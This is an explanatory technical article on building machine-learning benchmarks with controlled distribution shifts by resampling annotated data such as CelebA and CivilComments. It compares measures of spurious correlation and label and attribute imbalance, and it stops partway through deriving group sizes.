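# Building benchmark datasets with controlled, mixed distribution shifts by resampling annotated data

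## Distribution shift, groups and the annotated source data

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model is trained on and the data it is later used on, which researchers represent with a test set. Models often lose accuracy when the two differ. To study this loss, researchers want datasets in which they know what differs and by how much. One way to build them is to take a large annotated collection and choose how many examples of each kind go into the training set.

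The usual example is a hair-colour classifier trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with yes-or-no annotations such as *Blond Hair* and *Male*. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a standard image network on 162,770 of these photographs to tell blond hair from dark. Only 1,387 of them, about 0.85%, show men annotated with *Blond Hair*. On new photographs the network was right 94.8% of the time overall but only 41.1% of the time on blond men, which is worse than chance. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) reports a similar figure, 45%, for blond men under the same kind of training. Even in the group where it did worst, the network classified 99.9% of the training photographs correctly. It had more or less memorised the 1,387 blond men, which did not help it classify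 new photographs of blond men.

In this example, the label (y) that the model must predict is hair colour. The attribute (a) is gender as recorded by the annotators, another annotated property that the prediction should not depend on. A group is all examples with the same label and attribute values, so two binary variables give four groups: blond women, blond men, dark-haired women and dark-haired men. Blond men are the smallest group, and the other three contain the remaining 161,383 training photographs. Because most blond people in CelebA are women, a network can do well on most pictures by using signs of gender instead of hair colour. A dependence like this between attribute and label, present in training but absent from the test data, is called a spurious correlation.

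Training data can be imbalanced without any such correlation. If 100 photographs show 90 dark-haired people and 10 blond people, with equal numbers of men and women for each hair colour, gender doesn't predict hair colour, but the model sees few blond people of either sex. This is label imbalance. If the photographs instead show 90 women and 10 men, and half of each are blond, the label (hair colour) is balanced but the attribute (gender) is not. This is attribute imbalance. Real training sets usually mix all of these.

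The overall accuracy of 94.8% hides the failure because there are so few blond men. If they are as rare in the test set as in the training set, an error rate of 58.9% on them adds only half a percentage point to the total error. In a balanced test set, which has the same number of examples from every group, the same error rate would add almost 15 points. Many studies therefore report the worst-group error, which is the error rate in the group where the model does worst, here 58.9%. Because it is computed from one group alone, it does not depend on how common each group is in the test set. *OOD-Chameleon* (Jiang and Teney, 2024), a study of how to choose a training algorithm for a given shift, uses it for that reason. Balancing the test set still helps, because each group's error rate is then estimated from the same number of examples.

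### CelebA

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, built CelebA to train a system that recognizes facial attributes, without distribution shift in mind. The dataset contains some 200,000 photographs of about 10,000 people, roughly twenty of each, drawn from an existing face dataset called CelebFaces. Professional photographers took most of the photographs. Each one has forty binary attribute labels, more than eight million in total, and five marked key points on the face.

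It is not entirely clear who labeled CelebA. Liu and colleagues credit "a professional labeling company" and do not say how many people judged each picture. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* attributes the labels to a group of paid adult participants. Both accounts could be true, but neither shows how often two annotators would have agreed. CelebA includes only the final yes-or-no labels, unlike the comment data described below.

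The forty attributes include lasting features of a person (*Male*, *Pointy Nose*), momentary states (*Smiling*), things worn (*Eyeglasses*, *Wearing Hat*, *Wearing Lipstick*), and a few matters of taste (*Attractive*). Any of them can serve as the label and any other as the attribute, which allows 40 × 39 = 1,560 ordered pairs. Jiang and Teney, for example, use an open mouth as the label and lipstick as the attribute. The choice of pair also changes the availability of the spurious feature, that is, how easily a model can pick it up compared with the feature that defines the label.

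Liu and colleagues divided the collection by person. They used photographs of the first 8,000 people to train the network, those of another 1,000 to train the final classifiers, and those of the last 1,000 for testing. No one appears in more than one set, so a model cannot answer correctly just by recognizing a celebrity. However, the division does not balance the groups. Their system was 95% accurate on *Blond Hair*, but this figure combines men and women, so the same objection applies to it as to the 94.8% above.

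### CivilComments

The standard text source is an archive of comments from Civil Comments, which Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine-learning datasets, describes as a plug-in for independent news sites. The comments date from 2015 to 2017 and appeared on about 50 English-language sites. When the service closed in 2017, its owners released them for research. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) added the annotations that make the collection useful here. They worked at Jigsaw, the Google unit whose Perspective API scores comments for toxicity, and wanted real comments to test such scores for bias between mentions of different social groups.

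Their raters judged the toxicity of 1,804,875 comments, choosing between "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic". Borkan and colleagues defined a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would make someone want to leave the conversation. For about 450,000 of the comments, raters also answered questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?" by picking from fixed lists covering gender, sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity, and disability. The researchers preferred questions to a keyword search because people refer to identities in many ways, such as by mentioning "same-sex marriage".

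The 450,000 comments with identity labels are a quarter of 1.8 million, but *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) gives their share as 22%, which fits an archive of about 2 million comments. How the comments were selected matters more for resampling. Borkan and colleagues used models to preselect some of them so that raters would see identity mentions often. The subset is therefore not a random sample of what people wrote on news sites, and its proportions should not be treated as natural.

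Resampling requires a yes-or-no label for each comment, but annotators often disagree. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) reports that comments usually had ten annotators, though some had more than a hundred. The files that Hugging Face's *civil comments* loader reads store each toxicity rating as the fraction of annotators who assigned it. Researchers usually convert these fractions to binary labels by majority. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) does so for both toxicity and identity, and *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021) does so for toxicity. A comment that six out of ten raters found toxic then gets the same label of 1 as a comment that all ten found toxic, while one that four out of ten found toxic gets a 0. According to TensorFlow's description of the dataset, raters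 judging a reply also could not see the comment it responded to.

The attribute in this dataset is the mention of an identity in a comment, not the writer's identity and not necessarily the target's. *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* points out that a toxic comment labeled "female" refers to women, but the insult may be aimed at someone else. A comment can also mention several identities, so groups based on different identities overlap, whereas the four hair-and-gender groups of CelebA cannot.

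Toxicity varies a good deal with the identity mentioned. The counts and percentages below come from Borkan and colleagues; the last column multiplies them.

| Comments that mention | Number | Share toxic | Toxic comments (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (all comments) | 1,804,875 | 8.00% | 144,400 |
| male | 44,484 | 15.03% | 6,690 |
| female | 53,429 | 13.68% | 7,310 |
| homosexual | 10,997 | 28.38% | 3,120 |
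| transgender | 2,499 | 21.29% | 530 |
| heterosexual | 1,291 | 22.77% | 290 |

A model trained on comments like these can learn to treat the mention of an identity itself as a sign of toxicity. Borkan and colleagues saw this in an early version of the Perspective API. They gave it short template sentences, half of them toxic, and compared harmless sentences containing the word "homosexual" with toxic sentences that did not contain it. The harmless sentence received the lower toxicity score in only 43% of these pairs. The figure was 91% in a later version, for which the developers had added training data to even out toxicity across identity words.

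In *WILDS*, a benchmark of shifts that arise in actual use, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) turned the identity-labelled part into a fixed robustness test of 448,000 comments. They combined each of eight demographic identities with the two toxicity values to form 16 subsets. A study that resamples with one binary attribute uses one identity at a time and again has four groups, such as toxic and non-toxic comments with and without a mention of women.

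### Ways to obtain a shifted dataset

The most direct way to get training and test data that differ is to collect them in different places. Koh and colleagues include tissue slides from five hospitals and wildlife photographs from 323 camera traps, and hold back some hospitals or cameras for testing. The examples and the shift are real, but the researcher cannot control the shift. A new hospital may bring different equipment, staining and patients, and if accuracy drops, the researcher cannot tell from the drop alone which change caused it. It is also impossible to test what would have happened if the shift had been half as large.

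At the other extreme, a researcher can make the images. For the Waterbirds dataset, Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of the waterbirds in training stood in front of water and 95% of the landbirds in front of land. Of the 4,795 training images, 56 showed a waterbird on land. Colored MNIST tints handwritten digits, and dSprites consists of simple drawn shapes whose colour and form the researcher sets. Making the images gives the researcher complete control over the proportions, and if a group is too small, the researcher can produce more of it. However, pasted birds and tinted digits look nothing like the images a deployed model would receive, and a network may respond to traces of the editing.

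Resampling lies between these. The researcher leaves the photographs or comments as they are and decides only how many to draw from each group. For example, drawing 400 blond women, 100 blond men, 100 dark-haired women and 400 dark-haired men from CelebA gives a training set of 1,000 real photographs with equal numbers of blond and dark-haired people, equal numbers of men and women, and a strong correlation between hair color and gender. Changing the four numbers gives another training set from the same source. Jiang and Teney made 720 tasks (pairs of a training set and a test set) from CelebA in this way and another 720 from CivilComments, which is far more shifts than it would be practical to collect in the field.

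Resampling cannot create new examples. The CelebA training set has 1,387 blond men, so no resampling can draw 2,000 different ones from it. Sagawa and colleagues wanted test groups of equal size. They could arrange this for Waterbirds, where they controlled how the images were made, but they kept CelebA's official test set because they had no way to produce more blond men. A balanced CelebA test set is still possible if one leaves out most of the examples in the larger groups. The other limits are annotation errors and the possibility that robustness to constructed shifts may not carry over to shifts in real use, which Koh and colleagues warn about for constructed shifts generally.

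### From attribute proportions to a construction tool

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, supplied the reasoning behind treating a shift as a change of proportions. They factor the probability of an example x with attributes y¹ to yᴷ, one of which is the label, into two parts:

p(y¹, …, yᴷ, x) = p(y¹, …, yᴷ) · p(x | y¹, …, yᴷ)

The factor p(y¹, …, yᴷ) is how often each combination of attributes occurs, and p(x | y¹, …, yᴷ) is what examples with that combination look like. Wiles and colleagues assume a shift changes only the frequencies, so blond men may be rarer in training than in the test, but a blond man looks the same in both. This is a strong assumption for data from two hospitals, since two tumours with identical annotations may still look different under different stains. The assumption holds by construction when the training and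 test sets are both random draws from the same groups of one source dataset. This is the main reason resampled tasks are so easy to analyse, and it may also make them easier than tasks with real shifts.

In the framework of Wiles and colleagues, the test set contains every combination of attributes equally often, and the training set can differ from it in three ways. Attributes may be correlated, some attribute values may be scarce (which they call low-data drift), or some values may be missing, as when the training set has no red shapes. They applied the framework to six datasets, from the drawn shapes of dSprites to hospital slides, and trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods. To vary the strength of a spurious correlation, they kept all the correlated examples and changed the number of examples drawn from uncorrelated data.

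That design varies one kind of shift at a time. Jiang and Teney wanted mixtures of shifts because they aimed to learn, from many tasks, which algorithm suits which shift. Their tool takes a training-set size and the desired degrees of spurious correlation, label imbalance (which they call "label shift") and attribute imbalance ("covariate shift"), then calculates how many examples to draw from each of the four groups. The test set is always balanced. The tool handles only one binary label and one binary attribute, so it is narrower than the framework of Wiles and colleagues, but a researcher can use it to combine, for example, a mild correlation with a severe shortage of one label value.

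### Five training algorithms

Studies of such tasks compare ways of training a model on the same lopsided data. Jiang and Teney compare five methods that recur in much of the literature. All but the simplest require group labels, but only for the training examples.

**Empirical risk minimization (ERM)** is ordinary training, which aims to minimize a model's average loss over the training set. The loss measures how wrong the model is on an example. In the hair-colour case, blond men make up only 0.85% of the examples in that average, so a model that gets them wrong can still have a low average loss.

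**GroupDRO** (group distributionally robust optimization) minimizes the highest average loss of any group. The version by Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight for every group during training and raises it while that group's loss is high. The method does not help a network that already fits every training example, because no group has any loss left to reduce. On CelebA, GroupDRO and ERM both reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group in this case. With a much stronger penalty on large network weights, which prevents the perfect fit, GroupDRO reached 86.7% and ERM 37.8%.

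**Undersampling** discards examples from the larger groups until all groups are the size of the smallest. On the hair-colour data, it keeps 4 × 1,387 = 5,548 photographs and discards more than 157,000.

**Oversampling** keeps every photograph and repeats those from the smaller groups. If each draw picks one of the four groups with equal probability, blond men appear about 29 times as often as in ordinary training. The drawback is that the model trains on the same few men repeatedly.

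**Logit adjustment** changes the loss, not the data. A logit is the raw score a classifier gives each possible answer before converting the scores into probabilities. The adjustment makes the model separate the right answer from the wrong one by a wider margin for examples from small groups, so a blond man classified correctly by a narrow margin still adds to the loss.

### Building an imbalance and removing one

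The word "resampling" has two uses that are easy to confuse. Benchmark builders resample the source dataset before any training, usually to create an imbalance. Undersampling and oversampling are remedies that resample the resulting training set to remove the imbalance. Jiang and Teney do both to the same data in their experiments, one after the other.

Rebalancing the task with 400, 100, 100 and 400 photographs makes the groups equal again but does not recover the variety lost in building it. Undersampling leaves four groups of 100. Oversampling gives four groups of 400, but the 400 photographs of blond men are 100 photographs repeated four times each. CelebA contains many more photographs of blond men, which the person who built the task could have drawn, but the training algorithm has no access to them. A hospital with few scans of a rare disease has the same problem, because it cannot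 train on scans it never took.

Even when resampling restores the proportions, its effect depends on the dataset. Sagawa and colleagues compared sampling every group with equal probability to ERM, using the best settings for each. Equal sampling raised worst-group accuracy from 47.8% to 83.3% on CelebA and from 63.7% to 88.0% on Waterbirds. On MultiNLI, where the model must decide whether one sentence contradicts another and the word "never" is a misleading clue, worst-group accuracy fell from 66.4% to 64.8%. They suggest that the model came to fit the rare group extremely closely and the other groups less well.

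Wiles and colleagues trained their standard image networks with weighted resampling, which draws more often from under-represented parts of the training data. Their ResNet baseline therefore includes a remedy that the ERM models of Sagawa and colleagues lack, so a method's gains over the two baselines are not comparable.

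## How the degree of each shift is defined

To build a training set with a mild correlation and a severe label imbalance, a researcher has to put numbers on "mild" and "severe". Jiang and Teney use three shares of the training set, which they calculate from the sizes of the four groups. In the hair-colour case, with blond hair as label value 1 and *Male* as attribute value 1, the groups are:

| Group | Label y | Attribute a | Who is in it |
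|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | 1 | 1 | blond men |
| G₂ | 0 | 1 | dark-haired men |
| G₃ | 1 | 0 | blond women |
| G₄ | 0 | 0 | dark-haired women |

If G₁ to G₄ also stand for the number of examples in each group, and n for the total, the three degrees of shift are:

d_sc = (G₁ + G₄) / n

d_ls = (G₁ + G₃) / n

d_cs = (G₁ + G₂) / n

The degree of spurious correlation, d_sc, is the share of training examples whose label and attribute have the same value. The degree of label imbalance, d_ls, is the share with label value 1, and the degree of attribute imbalance, d_cs, is the share with attribute value 1.

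Jiang and Teney illustrate this with two shapes in two colours, where d_sc is 3/8, d_ls is 0.5 and d_cs is 5/8. With eight examples in total, the four groups contain 2, 3, 2 and 1 examples. The label and attribute agree in three examples (2 + 1), the label is 1 in four (2 + 2), and the attribute is 1 in five (2 + 3).

### Why 0.5 stands for "no shift"

The test set in these tasks is balanced, with each group making up a quarter of it, so all three shares are 0.5. A training share of 0.5 matches the test share, and Jiang and Teney take this to mean there is no shift. They are right if all three degrees are 0.5, because only a training set with four equal groups meets that condition. A single degree of 0.5 is harder to interpret, at least for d_sc.

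The convention depends on the test set. If 15% of people were blond in both training and test, there would be no label shift between the two, but d_ls would still be 0.15. The convention uses balance as a reference point and doesn't assume that real populations are balanced. Sagawa and colleagues give a reason not to tie the analysis to one test set. They treat the training data as a mixture of groups and allow the test data to be any other mixture of the same groups. A model's average loss on a mixture can't exceed its loss on the worst group in it, so the hardest possible test set consists of that group alone.

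The strength of a shift depends on how far its degree is from 0.5, whether above or below. Labels are equally imbalanced at a d_ls of 0.1 and a d_ls of 0.9, but a different label value is rare in each case. When d_sc is below 0.5, label and attribute disagree more often than they agree, and a value of 0.2 is as strong a correlation as 0.8 if label and attribute are otherwise balanced. The training set of 400 blond women, 100 blond men, 100 dark-haired women and 400 dark-haired men has a d_sc of 0.2 when *Male* is attribute value 1. If the researcher gives women the value 1 instead, d_sc becomes 0.8, although the photographs are the same.

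In Waterbirds, it is natural to say that the label and attribute agree when a waterbird stands in front of water, but for an open mouth and lipstick, one of the pairs that Jiang and Teney use, agreement depends only on how the values are coded.

### Agreement is different from dependence

A spurious correlation is a dependence between attribute and label, but d_sc measures how often they agree, which can be high even when they are independent. Suppose 90% of 1,000 examples have label 1, 90% have attribute 1, and the two are unrelated. Then 810 examples have both values at 1 and 10 have both at 0, so d_sc is 0.82. Under the 0.5 convention, this counts as a strong correlation, even though knowing the attribute does not help predict the label.

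The agreement to expect from independent variables, written e here, is:

e = d_ls · d_cs + (1 − d_ls)(1 − d_cs) = 0.5 + 2(d_ls − 0.5)(d_cs − 0.5)

The convention works when either the label or the attribute is balanced, because one of the brackets in the right-hand form is then zero and e is exactly 0.5. If both are unbalanced, e rises above 0.5 when their more common values have the same code and falls below it when they have opposite codes.

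d_sc is useful for describing a shortcut because it is the training accuracy of a model that simply gives the attribute as its answer, which is roughly how Jiang and Teney explain it. But a high d_sc doesn't establish that the attribute carries information about the label. In the example with 90% ones, a model that copies the attribute is right 82% of the time, while a model that always answers 1 is right 90% of the time.

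The phi coefficient (φ) measures dependence directly. It is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two variables that take only the values 0 and 1:

φ = (G₁G₄ − G₂G₃) / √[(G₁ + G₃)(G₂ + G₄)(G₁ + G₂)(G₃ + G₄)]

It is 0 when label and attribute are independent, 1 when they always agree and −1 when they never do. In terms of the three degrees:

φ = (d_sc − e) / (2√[d_ls(1 − d_ls) · d_cs(1 − d_cs)])

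When label and attribute are both balanced, this reduces to φ = 2d_sc − 1.

### The CelebA case

CelebA's proportions show how far the two measures can differ. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of 20 training algorithms on 12 datasets, gives the sizes of the largest group (71,629) and the smallest (1,387, the blond men) among the 162,770 training photographs. It also gives the gap between the larger and the smaller share, which is 0.70 for hair colour and 0.16 for gender. The rest is calculated from these figures and appears in neither paper.

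A gap of 0.70 means that about 15% of the photographs show blond people, and a gap of 0.16 means a split of 58% to 42% between the sexes. The group of 71,629 must be the dark-haired women. If it were the dark-haired men, men would make up 45% of the data and the gap would be only 0.10. Subtracting the 1,387 blond men from the 15% who are blond leaves about 23,000 blond women, and the remaining 66,750 or so are dark-haired men. The degrees are then:

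d_sc = (1,387 + 71,629) / 162,770 ≈ 0.45

d_ls ≈ 0.15

d_cs ≈ 0.42

e ≈ 0.15 × 0.42 + 0.85 × 0.58 ≈ 0.56

φ ≈ (1,387 × 71,629 − 66,750 × 23,000) / √(24,387 × 138,379 × 68,137 × 94,629) ≈ −0.31

The value of φ describes the shift in CelebA much better than the d_sc of 0.45, which suggests almost no shift. About 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, and the network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on this dataset misclassified most blond men. The value of φ also agrees with the Cramér's V of 0.31 that Yang and colleagues report for CelebA. Cramér's V is a measure of association that, for two binary variables, equals the absolute value of φ.

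If a researcher kept CelebA's proportions of blond people and men and set d_sc to exactly 0.5, blond hair and gender would still be correlated in the training set. Blond men would make up 3.5% of it, compared with 6.3% if the two attributes were independent, and φ would be about −0.16.

The next table compares CelebA with the other examples. CXRMultisite is a dataset of chest X-rays from two hospitals. The images were selected so that 90% of the patients with pneumonia come from one hospital and 90% of the healthy patients come from the other.

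| Training set | d_sc | d_ls | d_cs | Agreement if independent | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight shapes | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.50 | −0.26 |
| 400, 100, 100 and 400 photographs | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.60 |
| Independent, both 90% ones | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| CelebA (blond, male) | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.56 | −0.31 |
| Waterbirds (waterbird, water) | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
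| CXRMultisite (pneumonia, first hospital) | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.87 | 0.32 |

CelebA and CXRMultisite have almost the same correlation when measured by φ, but their d_sc values are 0.45 and 0.90. Fewer than 2% of the patients in CXRMultisite have pneumonia, so nearly all the agreement between diagnosis and hospital comes from healthy patients at the second hospital. Most of that agreement would occur even if diagnosis and hospital were independent.

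φ has a weakness of its own, which is that the shares of label and attribute limit how large it can get. With 15% blond people and 42% men, φ could not fall below about −0.36 even if CelebA contained no blond men at all, so −0.31 is close to the limit. Similar values of φ can also hide different situations. Blond hair is about 12 times as common among the women in CelebA as among the men. In CXRMultisite, by the same kind of calculation, pneumonia is about 70 times as common among patients from the first hospital as among those from the second.

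Yang and colleagues rely mainly on mutual information, I(A;Y), which is the average reduction in uncertainty about the label when one learns the attribute. They measure uncertainty by entropy, H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y), and scale the result so that 1 means perfect correlation:

normalized I(A;Y) = 2·I(A;Y) / (H(Y) + H(A))

Yang and colleagues measure the dependence between label and attribute using mutual information, which is zero only when the two are independent, doesn't change when the codes 0 and 1 are swapped, and works for any number of labels and attribute values. Agreement between label and attribute has no obvious meaning for a dataset such as NICO++, where they use 60 object classes and six kinds of surroundings. On the mutual information measure, CelebA scores 0.11 and Waterbirds 0.67. Recomputing these scores from their tables appears to require mutual information in natural-log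 units and entropies in bits. For label and attribute imbalance, they divide the entropy by its largest possible value, so 1 means perfectly balanced.

Jiang and Teney drew 60 combinations of degrees for CelebA. In 30 of them, only one degree departs from 0.5, so e is 0.5 and d_sc is a sound measure of correlation. In the other 30, all three shifts occur together, and d_sc can be misleading on its own. This does not affect the construction, because the three degrees and n together determine the four group sizes, from which one can calculate φ.

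### Other ways of dividing up the shifts

Jiang and Teney credit their three types to Yang and colleagues, who use the names spurious correlation, class imbalance and attribute imbalance. Yang and colleagues also have a fourth type, attribute generalization, for attributes that occur in the test data but not in training. The earlier framework of Wiles and colleagues includes many of the same shifts but divides them differently.

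Wiles and colleagues call two attributes spuriously correlated if, in training, knowing one makes a value of the other more likely than it would otherwise be. The independent example with 90% ones would therefore not count. Since they treat the label as one of the attributes, their low-data drift covers both label imbalance and attribute imbalance. Their unseen data shift occurs when a value is missing from training. They require at least two other values to remain so that a model can learn to ignore the differences between them, which rules out binary attributes.

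They also argue that these shifts can describe any change in a label and one attribute, because

p(y) = Σₐ p(y | a) · p(a)

and spurious correlation changes p(y | a) while the other two change p(a). Label imbalance does not fit this division well. In the earlier example of 90 dark-haired and 10 blond people, half of the photographs show men, so p(a) matches a balanced test set. The chance of being blond is 10% for both sexes instead of 50%, so the whole change is in p(y | a), even though gender says nothing about hair colour.

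Yang and colleagues start from Bayes' theorem. They describe an input x by its core features, x_core, which represent the label, and by its attributes a. The probability of a label given the input is then:

P(y | x) = [P(x_core | y) / P(x_core)] · [P(a | y, x_core) / P(a | x_core)] · P(y)

The first factor is assumed to be the same in the training and test data. Class imbalance changes P(y), and a spurious correlation raises the middle factor for attributes that often occur with a label.

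They also place attribute imbalance in the middle factor, which is harder to justify. If 90 of 100 photographs show women and half of each sex is blond, then women make up 90% of the blond people and 90% of everyone. Leaving the core features aside, the ratio is 1 for both women and men, so the imbalance changes nothing in the formula. If a model does worse on men after training on these photographs, it is probably because it saw only ten of them. Unlike a spurious correlation, which gives the model a misleading clue, pure attribute imbalance gives it too few examples of one group.

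Ye, Li and colleagues, in *OoD-Bench*, use two types and measure them on features z that do not cause the label. With p for the training distribution and q for the test distribution, diversity shift comes from features that occur in only one of them (the set S), and correlation shift from features that occur in both (the set T):

D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(p(z)·q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz

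The square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either distribution. They estimate these quantities using features learned by a network trained to tell training examples from test examples, so they need no attribute annotations. They assume that the label shares are the same in training and test, and suggest reweighting the data when the shares differ.

For an annotated binary attribute in a task with balanced labels and attributes, D_cor is the distance of d_sc from 0.5, which is 0.3 for the 400, 100, 100 and 400 photographs. D_div and D_cor can both be zero when the attribute is imbalanced. If a training set has 90 women and 10 men, half of each blond, D_div is zero because both sexes occur in training and test, and D_cor is zero because hair colour is evenly split within each sex in both sets. Jiang and Teney would give this training set a d_cs of 0.9 (with women as attribute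 value 1).

| Training data | Jiang and Teney | Wiles and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute predicts label | spurious correlation | spurious correlation | spurious correlation | correlation shift |
| One label value scarce | label shift | low-data drift | class imbalance | excluded by assumption |
| One attribute value scarce | covariate shift | low-data drift | attribute imbalance | zero on both measures |
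| One attribute value absent | d_cs of 0 or 1 | unseen data shift, if two values remain | attribute generalization | diversity shift |

Label shift and class imbalance are the same thing, as are Jiang and Teney's covariate shift and Yang and colleagues' attribute imbalance. The last column contains real disagreements, and there is a smaller one over missing groups. To detect attribute generalization, Yang and colleagues check whether any group in the test set is missing from training. A training set with only blond women and dark-haired men would count, although it contains both sexes and both hair colours. Under Wiles and colleagues' definition, the same data are just an extreme spurious correlation, because no value is unseen.

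### The same dataset under different definitions

These choices affect how researchers classify the two main source datasets, CelebA and CivilComments. Yang and colleagues find class imbalance in both, along with spurious correlation in CelebA and attribute imbalance in CivilComments. The table gives some of their measurements, with two other datasets for comparison.

| Dataset | Cramér's V | Normalized mutual information | Attribute balance (1 = even) | Label balance (1 = even) | Types of shift they assign |
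|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.61 | spurious correlation, class imbalance |
| CivilComments | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.67 | attribute imbalance, class imbalance |
| MultiNLI | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.99 | attribute imbalance |
| Waterbirds | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.78 | all three |

CelebA and CivilComments differ in degree. CivilComments has some correlation between identity mentions and toxicity, and any cut-off on mutual information between 0.04 and 0.11 would reproduce the classifications for spurious correlation. No single cut-off on label balance reproduces those for class imbalance, because NICO++ is classified as having class imbalance with a balance of 0.98, while the chest X-ray collection MIMIC-CXR, at 0.97, is not. The oddest case is MultiNLI, which is classified as having only attribute imbalance, even though Yang and colleagues themselves describe negation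 as highly correlated with contradiction in that dataset, and Sagawa and colleagues use it as an example of a spurious correlation.

Yi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer*, classify the shift in all four datasets as correlation shift. In their definition, only the shares of the attribute values within each label may change between training and test. The label shares stay the same, and so does how examples with a given label and attribute value look. They prove that if a model's output does not depend on the attribute among examples with the same label, its average loss is the same on every test distribution of this kind.

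This definition of correlation shift is wider than its name suggests. If the data change from equal numbers of men and women to 90% women at both hair colours, the attribute shares within each label change but the label shares do not. This counts as correlation shift, although gender and hair colour are independent before and after. For CivilComments, Yi and colleagues and Yang and colleagues could both be right under their own definitions. The definition is also narrower in one respect, because it excludes tasks whose label shares differ between training and test, such as one built from CelebA with 15% blond people in training and 50% in the test.

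The measured degree of a shift depends on the choice of attribute as much as on the choice of definition. Yang and colleagues treat the eight identities in CivilComments as one attribute with eight values, and its balance of 0.93 measures how evenly those values are represented. In Jiang and Teney's tasks, the attribute is whether a comment mentions one identity, for example women. By Borkan and colleagues' counts, about 12% of the comments with identity labels mention women, which gives a balance of only 0.53. The degree of shift measured for CivilComments as a whole is therefore a poor guide to the degree in a task made from one of its identities.

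### "Covariate shift" and changes in P(Y | X)

Covariate shift usually means that the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while the relation between an input and its label, P(Y | X), stays the same. Jiang and Teney describe it as a change in P(X) and measure it by the attribute shares. The term is accurate for the 90 women and 10 men, half of each blond, because photographs of women become more common but any particular photograph is as likely as before to show a blond person.

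The name "covariate shift" is less helpful in mixed tasks. Any change in the group shares, whether a shortage of blond people or of men, changes which photographs appear and so alters P(X). Covariate shift in the usual sense also includes new cameras, poor lighting and other changes that do not affect d_cs. Jiang and Teney acknowledge this among their limitations.

Changing d_cs while holding the other two degrees fixed can also change how well the attribute predicts the label. Suppose a task has a d_sc of 0.8 and the other two degrees are 0.5. Then label 1 applies to 80% of the examples with attribute value 1 and 20% of those with attribute value 0. If d_cs rises to 0.6 and the other two degrees stay fixed, these figures fall to 75% and 12.5%. Covariate shift in its usual sense would require them to stay at 80% and 20% if the input reveals the attribute, and for that the researcher would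 have to let d_ls rise to 0.56. "Attribute imbalance" is a better name than "covariate shift" because it describes what d_cs measures and implies nothing about P(Y | X).

Jiang and Teney also write that a spurious correlation implies a shift in P(Y | X), but whether it does depends on how clearly the input shows the label. In the earlier example of 400, 100, 100 and 400 photographs, 20% of the men in training are blond, compared with 50% in the balanced test set. If a man's hair is unmistakably blond, the probability that the right label is "blond" is 100% in both sets. The correlation makes such photographs rarer in training but doesn't change P(Y | X) for them.

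Now suppose the light is poor, and hair that looks like this is four times as common among blond men as among dark-haired men. In the balanced test set, the odds that the man is blond are 4 to 1, or 80%. In training, they are 4 × 100/400, or 1 to 1, which is 50%. For a woman with the same hair, the training odds are 4 × 400/100, or 16 to 1, about 94%. Here P(Y | X) does change, so a model that has learned the training probabilities perfectly will give the wrong probabilities on the test set.

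Jiang and Teney assume core features that always predict the label. If those features determine the label, P(Y | X) cannot change. The middle factor in Yang and colleagues' formula has the same problem. Once x_core determines y, also conditioning on y adds no information, so the ratio is 1 however strong the correlation is. Both definitions therefore need some inputs whose labels are uncertain. CivilComments has such inputs, since its annotators often disagreed. CelebA records no disagreement, so its labels don't show how many photographs are ambiguous. The degrees of shift avoid this problem because they depend only on the recorded labels and attributes.

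A change in P(Y | X) does not distinguish spurious correlation from label imbalance either. If 10% of each sex in the training set is blond, the odds that the same poorly lit photograph shows a blond person are 4 × 10/90, a probability of about 31%, for both men and women. A model can also fail without such a change. A network trained on CelebA could learn to use gender even if every photograph showed the hair clearly.

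## From chosen degrees to a sampled training set

Once a researcher has fixed the size of a training set and the three degrees of shift, only one set of group sizes fits them. The tool by Jiang and Teney calculates these sizes and draws that many examples from each group of the source dataset. In full, building a task takes seven steps:

1. Choose a label and an attribute, both binary, and count how many examples the source dataset has in each of the four groups.
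2. Choose the training-set size n and the degrees (d_sc, d_ls, d_cs).
3. Solve for the group sizes G₁ to G₄.
4. Check that none of them is negative and that the source dataset has enough examples for each.
5. Set aside a balanced test set.
6. Draw the required number of training examples at random from what remains of each group.
7. Recount the groups and record the degrees that the training set actually has.

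The last step matters because rounding can change the degrees slightly. Jiang and Teney's paper defines the degrees in the order d_sc, d_ls, d_cs but writes the tool's input triple as (d_cs, d_ls, d_sc), so it is easy to enter the values in the wrong order.

### Solving for the group sizes

There are four unknown group sizes and four equations, namely the definitions of the three degrees and G₁ + G₂ + G₃ + G₄ = n. The quickest way to solve them is to add up the three degrees. G₁, the group with both values at 1, counts towards all three, and every other group counts towards exactly one:

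d_sc + d_ls + d_cs = (3G₁ + G₂ + G₃ + G₄) / n = 2G₁/n + 1

This gives G₁. Since d_cs is the share of G₁ and G₂ together, subtracting G₁/n from it leaves G₂/n, and the same subtraction from d_ls and d_sc gives the other two groups:

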